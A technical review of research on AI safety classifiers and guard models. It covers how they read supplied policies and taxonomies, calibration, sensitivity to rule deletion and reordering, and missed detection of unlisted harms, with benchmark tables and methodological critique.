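In a conventional classifier with fixed outputs, category names are only there for people to read, so renaming output 7 doesn't change its score. GLiGuard is different because its input includes a schema (a list of tasks and possible labels) along with the message. Zaratiana and colleagues call this schema-conditioned classification.

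The schema gives the name of each task, followed by its labels, with a special marker before each label. The message comes after the schema. The model processes the whole sequence at once, and every position can draw on every other, so the list of numbers it computes at each label's marker reflects the label's text, the message and the other labels. A small network, shared by all the labels, turns each list into a score. For a choice such as safe or unsafe, the model compares the scores and picks the label with the highest one. For harm categories, it turns each score into a separate probability, so it can assign several categories to one message.

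Renaming a category changes this model's input, so it can change the score. Adding a category could also change the other categories' scores. In training, Zaratiana and colleagues shuffled the labels and dropped each one 15% of the time, which should make the model depend less on label order and on having a complete list. They report no test with renamed labels and leave a wider test of other schemas to future work.

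Category scores can also change the overall verdict. If GLiGuard assigns any harm category to a prompt, a fixed rule makes the final verdict "unsafe", even if the safe-or-unsafe task returned "safe". This rule raised F1 from 95.8% to 99.0% on HarmBench but lowered it from 73.0% to 69.0% on OpenAI's moderation benchmark. The rule can only add "unsafe" verdicts, so its effect is similar to lowering the threshold.

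### Testing a classifier on a different taxonomy

*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi et al., 2026) presents a classifier with 3 billion parameters that answers questions such as "Does this content promote violence?" with "yes" or "no". Whether "yes" means harmful depends on the question. In training, the same harmful text may appear with a question that fits it, where the answer is "yes", and with one about a neighbouring category, where the answer is "no". About 30% of the question wordings for images are inverted, as in "Is this image safe from violence?"

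Shieldstral's training taxonomy for generated examples has 73 narrow categories. Calvi and colleagues designed a separate taxonomy of 52 categories for the evaluation, none of which exactly matches a training category. For example, 15 training categories related to hate became four, and "WMDs" covers some of the same ground as "Indiscriminate Weapons". Shieldstral reached an F1 of 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is almost seven times as large and reasons before answering.

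A classifier can therefore perform well with unfamiliar category names. But the evaluation changed the categories' scope and grouping as well as their names, and did not test the same categories under their old names, so it can't measure the effect of naming. Language models also wrote and checked the test items.

Another test on a validation set compared differently trained versions of the model. The table gives the published F1 and other measures estimated from the published accuracy, precision and recall. A false alarm here is a "yes" answer about a text that shows a neighbouring kind of harm.

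| Version | F1 | Matching texts caught | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 61.1% | 46% | 8% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| With generated category pairs | 84.4% | 95% | About 50% | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| Merged model | 88.7% | 86% | About 13% | 2.2 | 0.0 |

Adding the generated pairs raised F1 by 23 points, but mostly by making the model much more likely to answer "yes". The model became only slightly better at telling neighbouring categories apart. This ability improved more when the developers merged the parameters of both versions with those of a general-purpose model.

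### Adding a third verdict

Binary labels force a classifier to mark content as either safe or unsafe, even when reasonable policies would treat that content differently. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) introduces a "controversial" label between "safe" and "unsafe". Operators can count controversial content as unsafe for a strict reading or as safe for a loose one.

To create the new label, the developers split their training data in half. On each half, they trained models with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that some flagged content more readily than others. These models classified the other half, and the developers labeled an item "controversial" if the stricter and looser models disagreed on it. The label therefore marks content whose verdict depends on how strict the classifier is. The report is inconsistent about which mix of examples produced the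 stricter models.

The table shows F1 on prompts for versions of the 4-billion-parameter guard trained with and without the third label. The averages cover all seven benchmarks in the comparison.

| Benchmark | Two labels | Three labels, strict | Three labels, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1% | 66.2% | 80.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2% | 67.9% | 80.2% |
| Aegis | 86.1% | 90.9% | 75.3% |
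| Average of seven | 85.8% | 85.6% | 85.1% |

The third label brings no average gain when it is read the same way on every benchmark. Choosing the better reading for each benchmark raises the average to 89.4%. The Qwen Team does this in its headline scores, which give the 8-billion-parameter guard an average of 90.0% on English prompts. With either reading alone, that guard scores about 86%, slightly below the 87.0% of PolyGuard, a competing guard with only one setting.

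The third label helps an operator who knows which reading of it fits the local policy. It works like a threshold with two positions, which is convenient when a guard returns only a word and no score. The comparison did not include a two-label guard with its threshold adjusted for each benchmark, which might have improved results as much.

### Label bias and contextual calibration

A model may favour one label whatever the content, for example because of the wording of its instructions. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction for this label bias called contextual calibration. The operator replaces the content with something empty, such as "N/A", and records the probability of each label. The correction divides the probabilities for a real message by these values and rescales the results to add up to 1:

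corrected score for a label ∝ P(label | message) / P(label | blank input)

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applied this correction to guard models, using a single space as the blank input. Llama Guard gave the space a 75.5% chance of being safe. If it gives a real message a 30% chance of being unsafe, the correction raises that to 57%, so the guard flags the message. With two labels, the correction is equivalent to lowering the threshold for flagging from 50% to 24.5%, so it can't improve how well the guard's scores separate safe messages from unsafe ones.

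The correction assumes that a blank input should favour neither label. This is doubtful for safety classifiers, because a blank message is safe. WildGuard gave a single space a 99.5% chance of being safe, and correcting for this makes it flag any message it gives more than a 0.5% chance of being unsafe.

Liu and colleagues measured how well confidence matches accuracy, using expected calibration error (ECE). This groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

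ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in group b and N is the total. If a guard is 95% confident in a group of verdicts but only 80% of them are correct, the gap for that group is 15 points. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE of the six guards tested on prompts, at 14.4%. Several guards gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence.

Contextual calibration reduced the average error on prompts for five of the six guards, but it raised WildGuard's to 24.1%. WildGuard's error fell almost to zero on two sets made up entirely of harmful prompts, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation benchmark. One would expect both changes if the correction made WildGuard flag nearly everything. On chatbot replies, contextual calibration increased the average error for seven of nine guards.

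A single correction also misses any bias that depends on content. When Liu and colleagues replaced chatbot replies with a space, Llama Guard 3 gave the blank reply an average 62.9% chance of being safe after a harmless prompt but 16.4% after a harmful one. The trained odds that Alloula and colleagues propose would also vary with the kind of harm, so a correction based on a guard's response to blank input would not remove them.

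### What calibration does for guard models now

Temperature scaling adjusts confidence without changing which label is most likely. It divides the model's raw label scores by a constant chosen using labelled examples. A constant above 1 makes the model less confident. In Liu and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling reduced the average error on replies for eight of nine guards, usually by only a few points.

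Temperature scaling can work better on a guard that outputs only a label. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that a single temperature reduced such a guard's expected calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5%. For a guard that reasoned before answering, 99.8% of scores were at 0 or 1, which left almost no room to adjust the threshold. With false alarms limited to 1%, this guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

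A strong classifier does not always have reliable confidence. Lek and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers they compared, but their confidence was less reliable than that of LLaDA-Guard, which had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE), at 8.75%. They also counted wrong verdicts given with over 90% confidence, because an operator who sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers would miss these errors.

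Developers can also improve calibration during training. In *Guarding the Meaning*, training guards to give paraphrases consistent scores also improved their calibration. *UniGuard* (2026) applies a similar idea to the same case presented in different formats, training the guard's confidence in one format towards the average probability it assigns to the correct label in the others. The default settings penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence because an operator can send an uncertain case to a human reviewer.

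## Does a classifier apply the policy it is given?

When an operator edits a policy, the classifier should change its verdicts on the content that the edit affects and keep its other verdicts the same. If the operator deletes a rule against theft, the classifier should label a request for help with hot-wiring a car as safe. If the operator only moves that rule to the end of the list, no verdicts should change. The judges that Alloula and colleagues tested often changed too few verdicts when a policy redefined familiar categories.

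### Training a model to read its policy

Inan and colleagues addressed this problem in Llama Guard (2023) by varying the category list between training examples. They dropped random categories that an example did not violate, and they shuffled the category numbers and corrected the answers to match. In some examples they dropped every violated category and changed the answer to "safe". The hot-wiring request could therefore be safe or unsafe, depending only on the list. A model that learns to follow the list perfectly will also label as safe any misuse that the operator forgot to include.

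A model trained on only six categories gets little practice with unfamiliar rules. To train DynaGuard, Hoover and colleagues wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand them to 5,000, and combined these into policies. Many of the rules have nothing to do with safety, such as a ban on offering discounts. GPT-4o labelled each training conversation against one rule at a time, because language models judge single rules most reliably, but DynaGuard had to learn to check a whole policy at once.

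The test set of their dataset, DynaBench, has 543 conversations, and its policies average 13.8 rules each. The table shows how training on different data changed the F1 of Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model with 4 billion parameters. WildGuard serves here as a conventional safety benchmark.

| Training data | F1 on WildGuard | F1 on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 26.7% |
| Safety datasets | 79.6% | 33.3% |
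| DynaBench | 68.0% | 75.4% |
| Both, with more examples | 74.5% | 71.8% |

Training on safety data nearly doubled the score on WildGuard but improved results on custom policies only slightly. Training on varied policies nearly tripled the score on DynaBench, though some of that gain may come from a lower threshold.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, released in October 2025, write out their reasoning about the policy before they label a text. The main test in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives a model several policies at once. The model gets credit for a text only if it labels the text correctly under every policy.

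| Model | All policies judged correctly |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, before the extra training | 32.1% |

These scores look low partly because a model must judge every policy correctly for its answer to count. If a model judged each of five policies correctly 80% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all five right only 33% of the time. At 86% per policy, that would rise to 47%. A modest improvement on each policy could therefore produce most of the gain in the table. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so readers can't convert the published scores into accuracy per policy.

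OpenAI also cautions that the models' written reasoning can contain language that doesn't reflect the policy they were given. In its published tests, OpenAI does not delete or reorder any rules.

### Deleting the rule that the content violates

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) ran both tests in *LPG*. They propose a competing guard, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses in existing guards, especially DynaGuard.

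The first test gave three models the conversations from a modified version of DynaBench, then removed either the whole policy or only the rules that a conversation violated. Without those rules, the correct verdict is "safe".

| Model | F1, full policy | F1, no policy | Turned to "safe" after deletion of the violated rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.9% | Below 6% | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 55.1% | Below 6% | 82% |
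| DynaGuard-8B | 56.6% | Below 6% | 36% |

Without any policy, the models called almost everything safe, so they evidently need one to flag these conversations. But a model could pass this test by flagging more conversations whenever it is given a list of rules, whatever the rules say. Deleting only the violated rules is a stricter test, and DynaGuard-8B did badly on it. It still flagged about two thirds of the conversations, even though, according to the labels, they violated none of the remaining rules.

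DynaGuard's training may explain this. Hoover and colleagues generated a conversation for each policy, so the training data probably included few examples of the same conversation paired with a policy that lacked the violated rule. Llama Guard's training deliberately included such examples. Some of DynaGuard's verdicts may also have been right, because another rule in a long policy can cover the same conduct. People would need to check the shortened policies to rule that out.

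Qwen3-4B's 64% is less impressive than it looks. A model's accuracy and F1 together determine the share of all items that it correctly flagged:

share correctly flagged = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (2 × (1 − F1))

Qwen3-4B, with an accuracy of 63.05%, correctly flagged about 7% of the test set. A smaller DynaGuard model correctly flagged about 23% of the same set, so at least that many of the items are violations. Qwen3-4B therefore caught at most about 30% of the violations when given the full policy. A model that so rarely flags anything may return to "safe" for almost any reason. With reasoning switched on, the same model caught about three times as many violations and still reversed 82% of its verdicts when the rules were deleted. Those reversals are much better evidence that it was using the rules.

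Li and colleagues compared DynaGuard-8B with a model half its size, not with Qwen3-8B, the same-sized model from the family that Hoover and colleagues fine-tuned. Their experiment therefore does not establish their conclusion that DynaGuard's specialised training weakened an ability that general-purpose models retain.

### Changing the order of the rules

For the second test, Li and colleagues used 2,000 examples from GuardSet-X, a benchmark that pairs content with rules, and changed only the order of the rules. They also added GuardReasoner, a guard model trained to write out its reasoning, to this test.

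| Model | Accuracy, original order | Average accuracy, other orders | Same verdict whatever the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.60% | 72.83% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.25% | 77.68% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.70% | 67.07% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.65% | 74.23% | 86.7% |

DynaGuard-8B lost the most accuracy, although its verdicts were the second most consistent. It changed its verdict on only about 13% of the examples, but its accuracy fell by 7.4 points, so at least three quarters of those changes were from right to wrong. GuardReasoner-3B changed its verdict on about a third of the examples and became more accurate. The original order evidently suited DynaGuard-8B but not GuardReasoner-3B. The accuracy gap between them was 21 points in the original order and 7 points in the others, so a benchmark that uses a single order can misrepresent the gap between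 two guards.

The large standard deviations of the consistency scores, from 31 to 47 points, add no information beyond the averages, though Li and colleagues also cite them as a sign that many verdicts flip arbitrarily. Any yes-or-no measure with an average of 80% has a standard deviation of 40 points, because √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4.

The table has no control showing how often verdicts change when the order stays the same. In a separate check on 100 GuardSet-X examples, with randomness deliberately turned up, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 2.3 points for GuardReasoner-3B and 1.0 point for DynaGuard-4B. Noise of that size is unlikely to explain changes of 6 or 7 points on 2,000 examples, but it could account for some of the individual verdicts that changed.

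### A guard that names the rule

Li and colleagues' own guard, Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG), is built on Qwen3-4B, and its training is meant to remove the clues that let a model ignore the text of the rules. Each of about 40,000 training examples comes with a newly drawn policy in random order, so a rule's position carries no information. In the general safety data, each policy has 4 to 10 rules, and 30% of these policies also include one or two rules from another dataset. When LPG flags something, it must give the number of the violated rule, as in "unsafe, policy 4". The policy for an unsafe example always includes the violated rule. The description of the training does not mention Llama Guard's step of removing that rule and changing the answer.

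LPG also reasons without writing. A model normally produces its reasoning one word or word fragment at a time, and Qwen3-4B took more than 8 seconds per item this way. LPG takes ten silent steps instead, four for the user's intent and six for the relevant rules. At each step, a small network converts the numbers in the model's last layer into the next input. Training minimises a weighted sum of four errors:

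loss = 2 × L_out + 10 × L_distill + L_ref + 0.5 × L_explain

L_out measures errors in the verdict and rule number. L_distill measures how far the model's internal activity after the silent steps differs from its activity after reading a full written explanation. L_ref preserves the model's ability to write such explanations, and L_explain measures how well the model can reconstruct a summary of the reasoning from the silent steps. When Li and colleagues removed the part of L_distill that applies at the start of the verdict, accuracy on GuardSet-X fell by nearly 20 points.

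The guard was tested on an altered version of DynaBench. The rules were shuffled in half of the policies. For 30% of the violations, the violated rules were deleted and the correct answer was changed to "safe".

| Guard | GuardSet-X accuracy | Original DynaBench accuracy | Altered DynaBench accuracy | Average time per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPG-4B | 96.85% | 73.90% | 72.19% | 0.7 seconds |
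| DynaGuard-4B | 81.00% | 71.82% | 59.48% | 0.2 seconds |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.65% | Not reported | 71.82% | 1.3 seconds |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.25% | 67.40% | 65.01% | 8.4 seconds |

LPG's large lead on GuardSet-X is weak evidence for its design because LPG, unlike DynaGuard, was trained on 7,491 other examples from the same source. On the altered DynaBench, LPG beat DynaGuard-8B by 0.37 points, or two conversations in a test set of 543. It compares more favourably with DynaGuard-4B, which is the same size: DynaGuard-4B's score fell by 12 points after the alterations, while LPG's fell by less than 2.

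Li and colleagues suggest that DynaGuard overfitted to the original DynaBench, and write that its training included the split they tested. But Hoover and colleagues say that their training and test policies share no rules. Both could be partly right, since a model can adapt to a dataset's style without having seen its test rules.

The silent steps account for some of LPG's performance. A version trained on the same data without them scored 68.14% on DynaBench, about 4 points lower than LPG. Li and colleagues do not report LPG's results on the original deletion and reordering tests. The altered DynaBench combines shuffled, deleted and unchanged policies into one score, so that score does not show how often LPG changes its verdict when the violated rule is deleted.

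### Image guards trained on a single policy

Guards that screen images have the same difficulty. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, March 2026) presents a benchmark that labels each image as safe or unsafe under each of five policies. Each of its 62 pairs contains an unsafe image and a copy edited to remove the offending detail, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. The policies range from L1, under which every image is safe, to L5, which forbids even a kiss and under which 59% of the images are unsafe.

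They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model that reads images, on one policy at a time. Fine-tuning taught it to imitate correct answers, while reinforcement learning rewarded the model's own answers when their verdicts were correct. The table gives accuracy for L1 and F1 for the others.

| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 20.6% | 37.4% | 70.9% | 70.3% |
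| Fine-tuning on L1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on L4 | 62.7% | 14.6% | 41.0% | 73.7% | 58.4% |
| Fine-tuning on L5 | 40.7% | 19.2% | 41.0% | 73.0% | 84.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on L5 | 42.4% | 18.4% | 37.8% | 71.6% | 72.9% |

The L1 result is dramatic but unsurprising, because every training answer was "safe" and the model learned to give only that answer. The other rows are more informative, and they don't support Piao and colleagues' conclusion that existing guards cannot generalise across policies at all. Fine-tuning on L5 raised the L5 score by 14 points, lowered the L1 score by 7, and changed the others by less than 4. Fine-tuning on L4 caused a larger drop, of 12 points on L5. With so few images, a handful of verdicts may account for a difference of 2 or 3 points.

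Reinforcement learning on L5 reduced performance on L1 slightly less than fine-tuning did, but it also improved performance on L5 much less. Piao and colleagues trained a guard by reinforcement learning alone, and it averaged 45.6% over the five policies, below the starting model's 48.7%. Training on edited image pairs raised the average to 49.4%, so their method beat the starting model by only 0.7 points on the benchmark they designed to measure adaptability.

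### Pairs that differ only in the policy

*PolicyShiftGuard* uses a stricter score. Each of its test prompts contains seven rules, one per risk area, such as nudity or regulated goods. It pairs almost all of its 265 images with some policies that allow them and others that block them. For example, a medical policy might allow nudity that a family policy forbids.

The researchers take every pair of prompts that share an image and an area of risk but have opposite correct answers. The Policy Shift Score (PSS) for a group of such pairs is:

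group score = pairs with both verdicts correct / all pairs in the group

The overall score is the average over the groups. A guard that blocks everything or passes everything gets half the verdicts in every pair right and has a PSS of zero. Scoring both guards at zero is an advantage over a deletion test that only counts how often a model outputs "safe".

The table compares F1 and PSS. "Familiar" policies belong to the family that the PolicyShiftGuard models trained on, and "held-out" policies do not. The other models trained on neither set.

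| Model | F1, familiar | PSS, familiar | F1, held-out | PSS, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.9% | 2.0% | 56.1% | 2.7% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 63.6% | 4.2% | 54.7% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.0% | 9.5% | 12.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.0% | 45.4% | 74.2% | 55.9% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.8% | 73.8% | 67.0% | 70.4% |

Qwen2.5-VL-3B has a fairly good F1 on the familiar policies but a PSS close to zero. Its accuracy on those policies is exactly 50%, so it probably blocks nearly everything. The larger Qwen2.5-VL model mostly makes the opposite error, allowing content it should block. Neither model adapts to the policy, although F1 alone would make the 3B model look far better.

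PolicyShiftGuard's training has two stages. The first shuffles the rules and changes their names, much as LPG's training does. The second uses pairs in which one policy blocks an image and the other allows it. If s is the model's score for blocking the image, the central part of the second stage is:

pair loss = max(0, m − [s(blocking policy) − s(allowing policy)])

The loss is zero once the score under the blocking policy exceeds the score under the other policy by at least the margin m. Flagging everything more readily, which amounts to a threshold shift, raises both scores equally and so does not reduce the loss.

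With the pair loss, the 7-billion-parameter model had an average F1 of 76.9%. Without it, the same second stage gave 59.2%, which is worse than stopping after the first stage (72.9%). Shuffling the rules raised the larger model's average F1 by 7.2 points but lowered its PSS on the held-out policies by 9.7 points. Random rule order can stop a guard from relying on position, but it doesn't ensure that the guard can distinguish what a new policy allows from what it prohibits.

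Written reasoning also had a different effect here than in the deletion test. Versions trained to reason in the first stage had an average F1 of 64.0%, compared with 72.9% for versions trained to answer directly. The findings are compatible because Li and colleagues had switched on a general-purpose model's reasoning without training it further. Still, an operator can't assume that a reasoning guard follows policies better.

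### Rewriting the rules during training

In *SingGuard*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) extended the idea of opposite answers to both text and images. They showed their guard the same content with the full policy, part of it, a single rule, or a reworded version. They also edited the rules by adding an exemption, widening a definition or requiring clearer evidence of intent, and worked out the correct answer again after each edit. A separate language model proposed new rules, and other models checked that the rules were general and applied to the content.

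Their test has 2,000 examples in four equal groups. The default verdict is the one the guard's standard policy would give, and the correct verdict depends on the policy supplied. The table shows accuracy for SingGuard, with and without written reasoning, and for a general-purpose model.

| Default verdict | Correct verdict | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard, direct | SingGuard, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
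| Unsafe | Unsafe | 52.4% | 76.4% | 75.8% |
| Safe | Safe | 94.4% | 89.2% | 91.6% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 73.8% | 68.0% | 72.2% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 38.0% | 54.2% | 57.0% |
| Average | | 64.7% | 72.0% | 74.2% |

SingGuard's advantage comes entirely from the two groups where the correct answer is "unsafe", and it did slightly worse than Qwen3-VL-8B on content that the policy allowed. This is probably partly because SingGuard has a lower threshold for answering "unsafe", but it is also better at distinguishing what the policy forbids from what it allows. With the groups pooled, SingGuard with reasoning caught 66% of violations, compared with 45% for Qwen3-VL-8B, while its false alarm rate was only slightly higher (18% compared with 16%). These rates imply a d′ of about 1.3 for SingGuard and 0.9 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

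The last group is the hardest because only a new rule prohibits its content. Even with reasoning, SingGuard missed 43% of this content. Qwen3-32B, a larger general-purpose model with reasoning and no training on altered policies, missed 48% and averaged 70.9% over the four groups. A bigger model that reasons can therefore provide much of SingGuard's advantage over Qwen3-VL-8B, though it uses more compute per item.

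### Do the remedies work on unfamiliar policies?

A guard could do well on all of these tests by learning a large but limited set of rules. Operators need to know whether it can apply a rule unlike any in its training.

There is fairly good evidence that DynaGuard applies the policy it is given. On DynaBench's unfamiliar rules, DynaGuard-8B reached an F1 of 73.1%, compared with 70.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.1% for Llama Guard 3. The comparison with Llama Guard is somewhat unfair, because Hoover and colleagues had to present the whole policy to it as one custom category. They also tested DynaGuard on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions about how to write a response. DynaGuard checked answers from another model, Ministral-8B, and explained any violations so that Ministral could revise its answers. Ministral's accuracy rose from 57.3% to 63.8%, whereas feedback from three other guard models did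 not improve it.

Yet DynaGuard also kept flagging conversations after the rule they violated was removed from the policy. Recognising violations of a new rule and noticing that a rule is missing are different abilities, and most tests that use unfamiliar policies measure only the first.

PolicyShiftGuard's held-out pairs measure both. On its 12 held-out policies, the larger model's PSS fell by only 3 points, but its accuracy fell from 86.3% to 69.9%. Gemini 3 Flash reached 78.3% without special training, and people reached 90%. The held-out policies cover the same seven risk areas as the training policies, so they test new boundaries more than new subjects. The results on Piao and colleagues' benchmark are more persuasive because other researchers wrote its five policies. PolicyShiftGuard-7B averaged 61.7% there, 13 points above the model it started from.

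LPG's results on outside benchmarks are mixed. On PolicyGuardBench, which tests whether software agents break rules on websites, its F1 was 77.9%, barely above DynaGuard-4B's 77.0% and well below GPT-4o's 87.8%. LPG led DynaGuard-4B by 10 points on HarmBench and 3 on WildGuard's test set. But a guard could score well on both without using the policy, because the harms are conventional and the policies, which Li and colleagues wrote, always included the rule that an unsafe example violated.

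The evidence for SingGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard is harder to assess. Bai and colleagues generated SingGuard's test rules in much the same way as its training rules, so a good score may partly reflect familiarity with that style of rule. OpenAI does not say how closely the policies in its internal test of gpt-oss-safeguard resemble those used in training. It reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still outperform the model, and suggests considering a dedicated classifier for more complex risks.

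## Does naming expected threats reduce detection of unlisted ones?

Listing phishing and malware in a classifier's prompt is meant to help it catch more of both, but might also reduce its detection of other threats. The classifier could follow the list literally and pass anything not on it. It could detect an unlisted kind of harm but label it as one of the listed kinds. Or it could give less weight to signs of harm that the list doesn't mention, even when told to flag anything harmful.

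### When the list is the whole policy

The default prompt in *SingGuard* has the model judge content only against the listed risk categories, and defines "Safe" as content that matches none of them. The paper acknowledges that, as a result, "uncovered risks may still be labeled safe".

*GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tests general-purpose models under a "default-permit" convention, which allows everything that no rule forbids. Its rules for comments on a news livestream forbid hatred based on nationality. Its rules for an esports chat forbid hatred based on religion or sexual orientation but don't mention nationality, so a comment expressing hatred based on nationality can be a violation on the livestream but acceptable in the chat.

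Passing the comment in the esports chat is correct under the policy, but it may still be a security gap. The operator may have left nationality out on purpose or forgotten it, and nothing in the prompt indicates which.

SingGuard's test of changing policies gives some idea of how much unlisted harm goes unflagged. It includes 500 examples that are harmful by the guard's default standard but break none of the supplied rules. The benchmark counts an "unsafe" verdict on these examples as an error, even though the model has caught unlisted harm. The table converts the published accuracy figures into the share of content flagged. "Listed harm" is harmful content that one of the supplied rules covers.

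| Model | Listed harm flagged | Unlisted harm flagged | Harmless content flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.4% | 26.2% | 5.6% |
| SingGuard, direct | 76.4% | 32.0% | 10.8% |
| SingGuard, reasoning | 75.8% | 27.8% | 8.4% |

The models flagged unlisted harm three to five times as often as harmless content, but still passed about 70% of it. SingGuard with reasoning has a d′ of about 2.1 for listed harm and 0.8 for unlisted harm, compared with 1.6 and 1.0 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Training on changing policies may therefore have made SingGuard slightly worse at separating unlisted harm from harmless content, though chance could explain a difference of that size. The table can't show how much the rules themselves reduced detection of unlisted harm, because the models did not judge the same content under a general instruction to flag harm.

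A classifier that ignores its policy may catch more unlisted harm than one that follows it. DynaGuard-8B, for example, still flagged most conversations after Li and colleagues deleted the rules those conversations violated. This failure would have helped an operator who had forgotten to write those rules. Dong and colleagues also found that models had trouble updating their verdicts when rules became more permissive.

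This protection is unreliable. It covers only the harms the model learned about in training, and it causes false alarms on content the operator has deliberately allowed, such as a question about sexual health in a medical forum.

### Removing half of the categories

In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a text-and-image guard to flag unlisted harm without assigning it to a listed category. During training, they randomly removed categories from the taxonomy in the prompt. Unlike in Llama Guard's training, the correct answer stayed "unsafe" even when the violated category was missing. The guard also had to generate a name for the missing category.

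The training rewarded the model for correct safety verdicts and gave it up to one more point for how it handled the category. It earned half a point for recognising whether the right category was on the list, and the other half for picking that category or, if it was missing, inventing a name with a similar meaning.

Yu and colleagues removed a random half of the categories from each taxonomy and showed the models unsafe content. The models first had to decide whether any remaining category fitted the content. The table summarises the models' F1 scores on seven test sets.

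| Model | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.0% | 43.2% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.7% | 57.1% | 43.0% |
| ProGuard-3B | 39.2% | 55.4% | 49.4% |
| ProGuard-7B | 56.9% | 67.9% | 62.3% |

Yu and colleagues report that Gemini and GPT-4o-mini tended to force unlisted harm into the remaining categories. Gemini's scores imply that it recognised only about 15% to 19% of the unlisted harm as unlisted, assuming at least half of its "no category fits" answers were right. The prompt printed in the paper includes an instruction not to "force-fit into an unrelated category". If both models received that prompt, the instruction did not solve the problem.

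ProGuard-7B's lead over Gemini shows that it rejects the listed categories more often, but is weak evidence that it can tell when none of them fits. If half of the test items belonged to removed categories, a model that always answered "no category fits" would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, for an F1 of 67%. ProGuard-7B's average F1 was lower than this, and it reached 67% on only two of the seven test sets. The real baseline depends on how many test items belonged to removed categories, which Yu and colleagues don't report.

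The models then had to name the missing category. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how close each name was to the real one, ProGuard-7B averaged 21, Gemini 13 and GPT-4o-mini less than 2. ProGuard had an advantage because Yu and colleagues had trained it to maximise this score.

### Naming the wrong category and missing the harm

ProGuard's test doesn't show whether an incomplete list makes models miss harm, because all of the content was unsafe and the scores measured only how the models handled categories. If Gemini labels a message about animal cruelty as "violence", the operator can still block it. The wrong label matters when the operator's response depends on the category, for example if suicidal messages go to a crisis team and threats go to the police. Wrong labels also make new threats harder to notice, since a new kind of scam that the classifier labels as phishing will appear in the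 records only as more phishing.

An imprecise classifier can catch harm that the operator didn't list. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 in *ShieldGemma* with a prompt that covers one kind of harm at a time. It classified 76% of the hate speech in their test data as harassment. They treat this as a failure to distinguish the two, but an operator whose prompt mentioned only harassment would have caught about three quarters of the hate speech. This overlap is probably unusually large, because many hateful messages also harass someone. A rule against harassment is unlikely to catch many requests for bomb-making instructions, for example.

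### Does a list draw attention away from other harm?

Bruner's theory predicts that an expected category can mask others, and some content moderation results look like masking. Dong and colleagues asked models to identify every violation in 1,400 posts, many of which contained several. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 0.79 with all labels pooled, which gives common categories the most weight, but only 0.54 when the categories' individual scores were averaged. Dong and colleagues conclude that models flag frequent violations and overlook rarer ones in the same post.

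But F1 is lower for rare categories even when a model detects them as well as common ones. In this test, 575 posts contained insults and 34 involved drug abuse. Suppose a model caught 80% of each and wrongly applied each label to 2% of the other posts. Its F1 would be 0.87 for insults and 0.61 for drug abuse, because false alarms would make up half of the drug-abuse labels. This effect alone could produce a gap as large as Gemini's.

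The task named every category, so the test measures competition between listed harms. To find out whether a list draws attention away from unlisted harms, researchers would have to omit a category from the list but still ask the model to flag everything harmful.

### One policy per prompt or several

Google's ShieldGemma guards check one policy at a time. To screen a message for six kinds of harm, the operator runs the model six times and uses the highest probability as the overall score. Each run leaves the other five harms unlisted, but together the runs cover all six.

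Putting all the policies in one prompt would require fewer model calls. In *Checking multiple policy rules*, a discussion on ShieldGemma's Hugging Face page, AmenRa asked whether this would work. The developers replied that they had trained and evaluated the model on single policies and did not expect it to do well with several. Users in the discussion reported very poor performance and a "dramatic drop", but gave no figures. gaussfer reported the same problem in *Check for all the policies at once*, and a Google representative attributed it to the longer prompt.

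These reports suggest that adding rules can reduce detection of listed harm, at least in a guard trained on one rule at a time. They don't show whether the cause is prompt length, the unfamiliar format or competition between the rules. They also provide no evidence about harm that none of the rules cover.

Separate runs can increase false alarms. If each of six runs wrongly flags 3% of harmless messages, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one run flags a harmless message is:

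1 − 0.97⁶ = 17%

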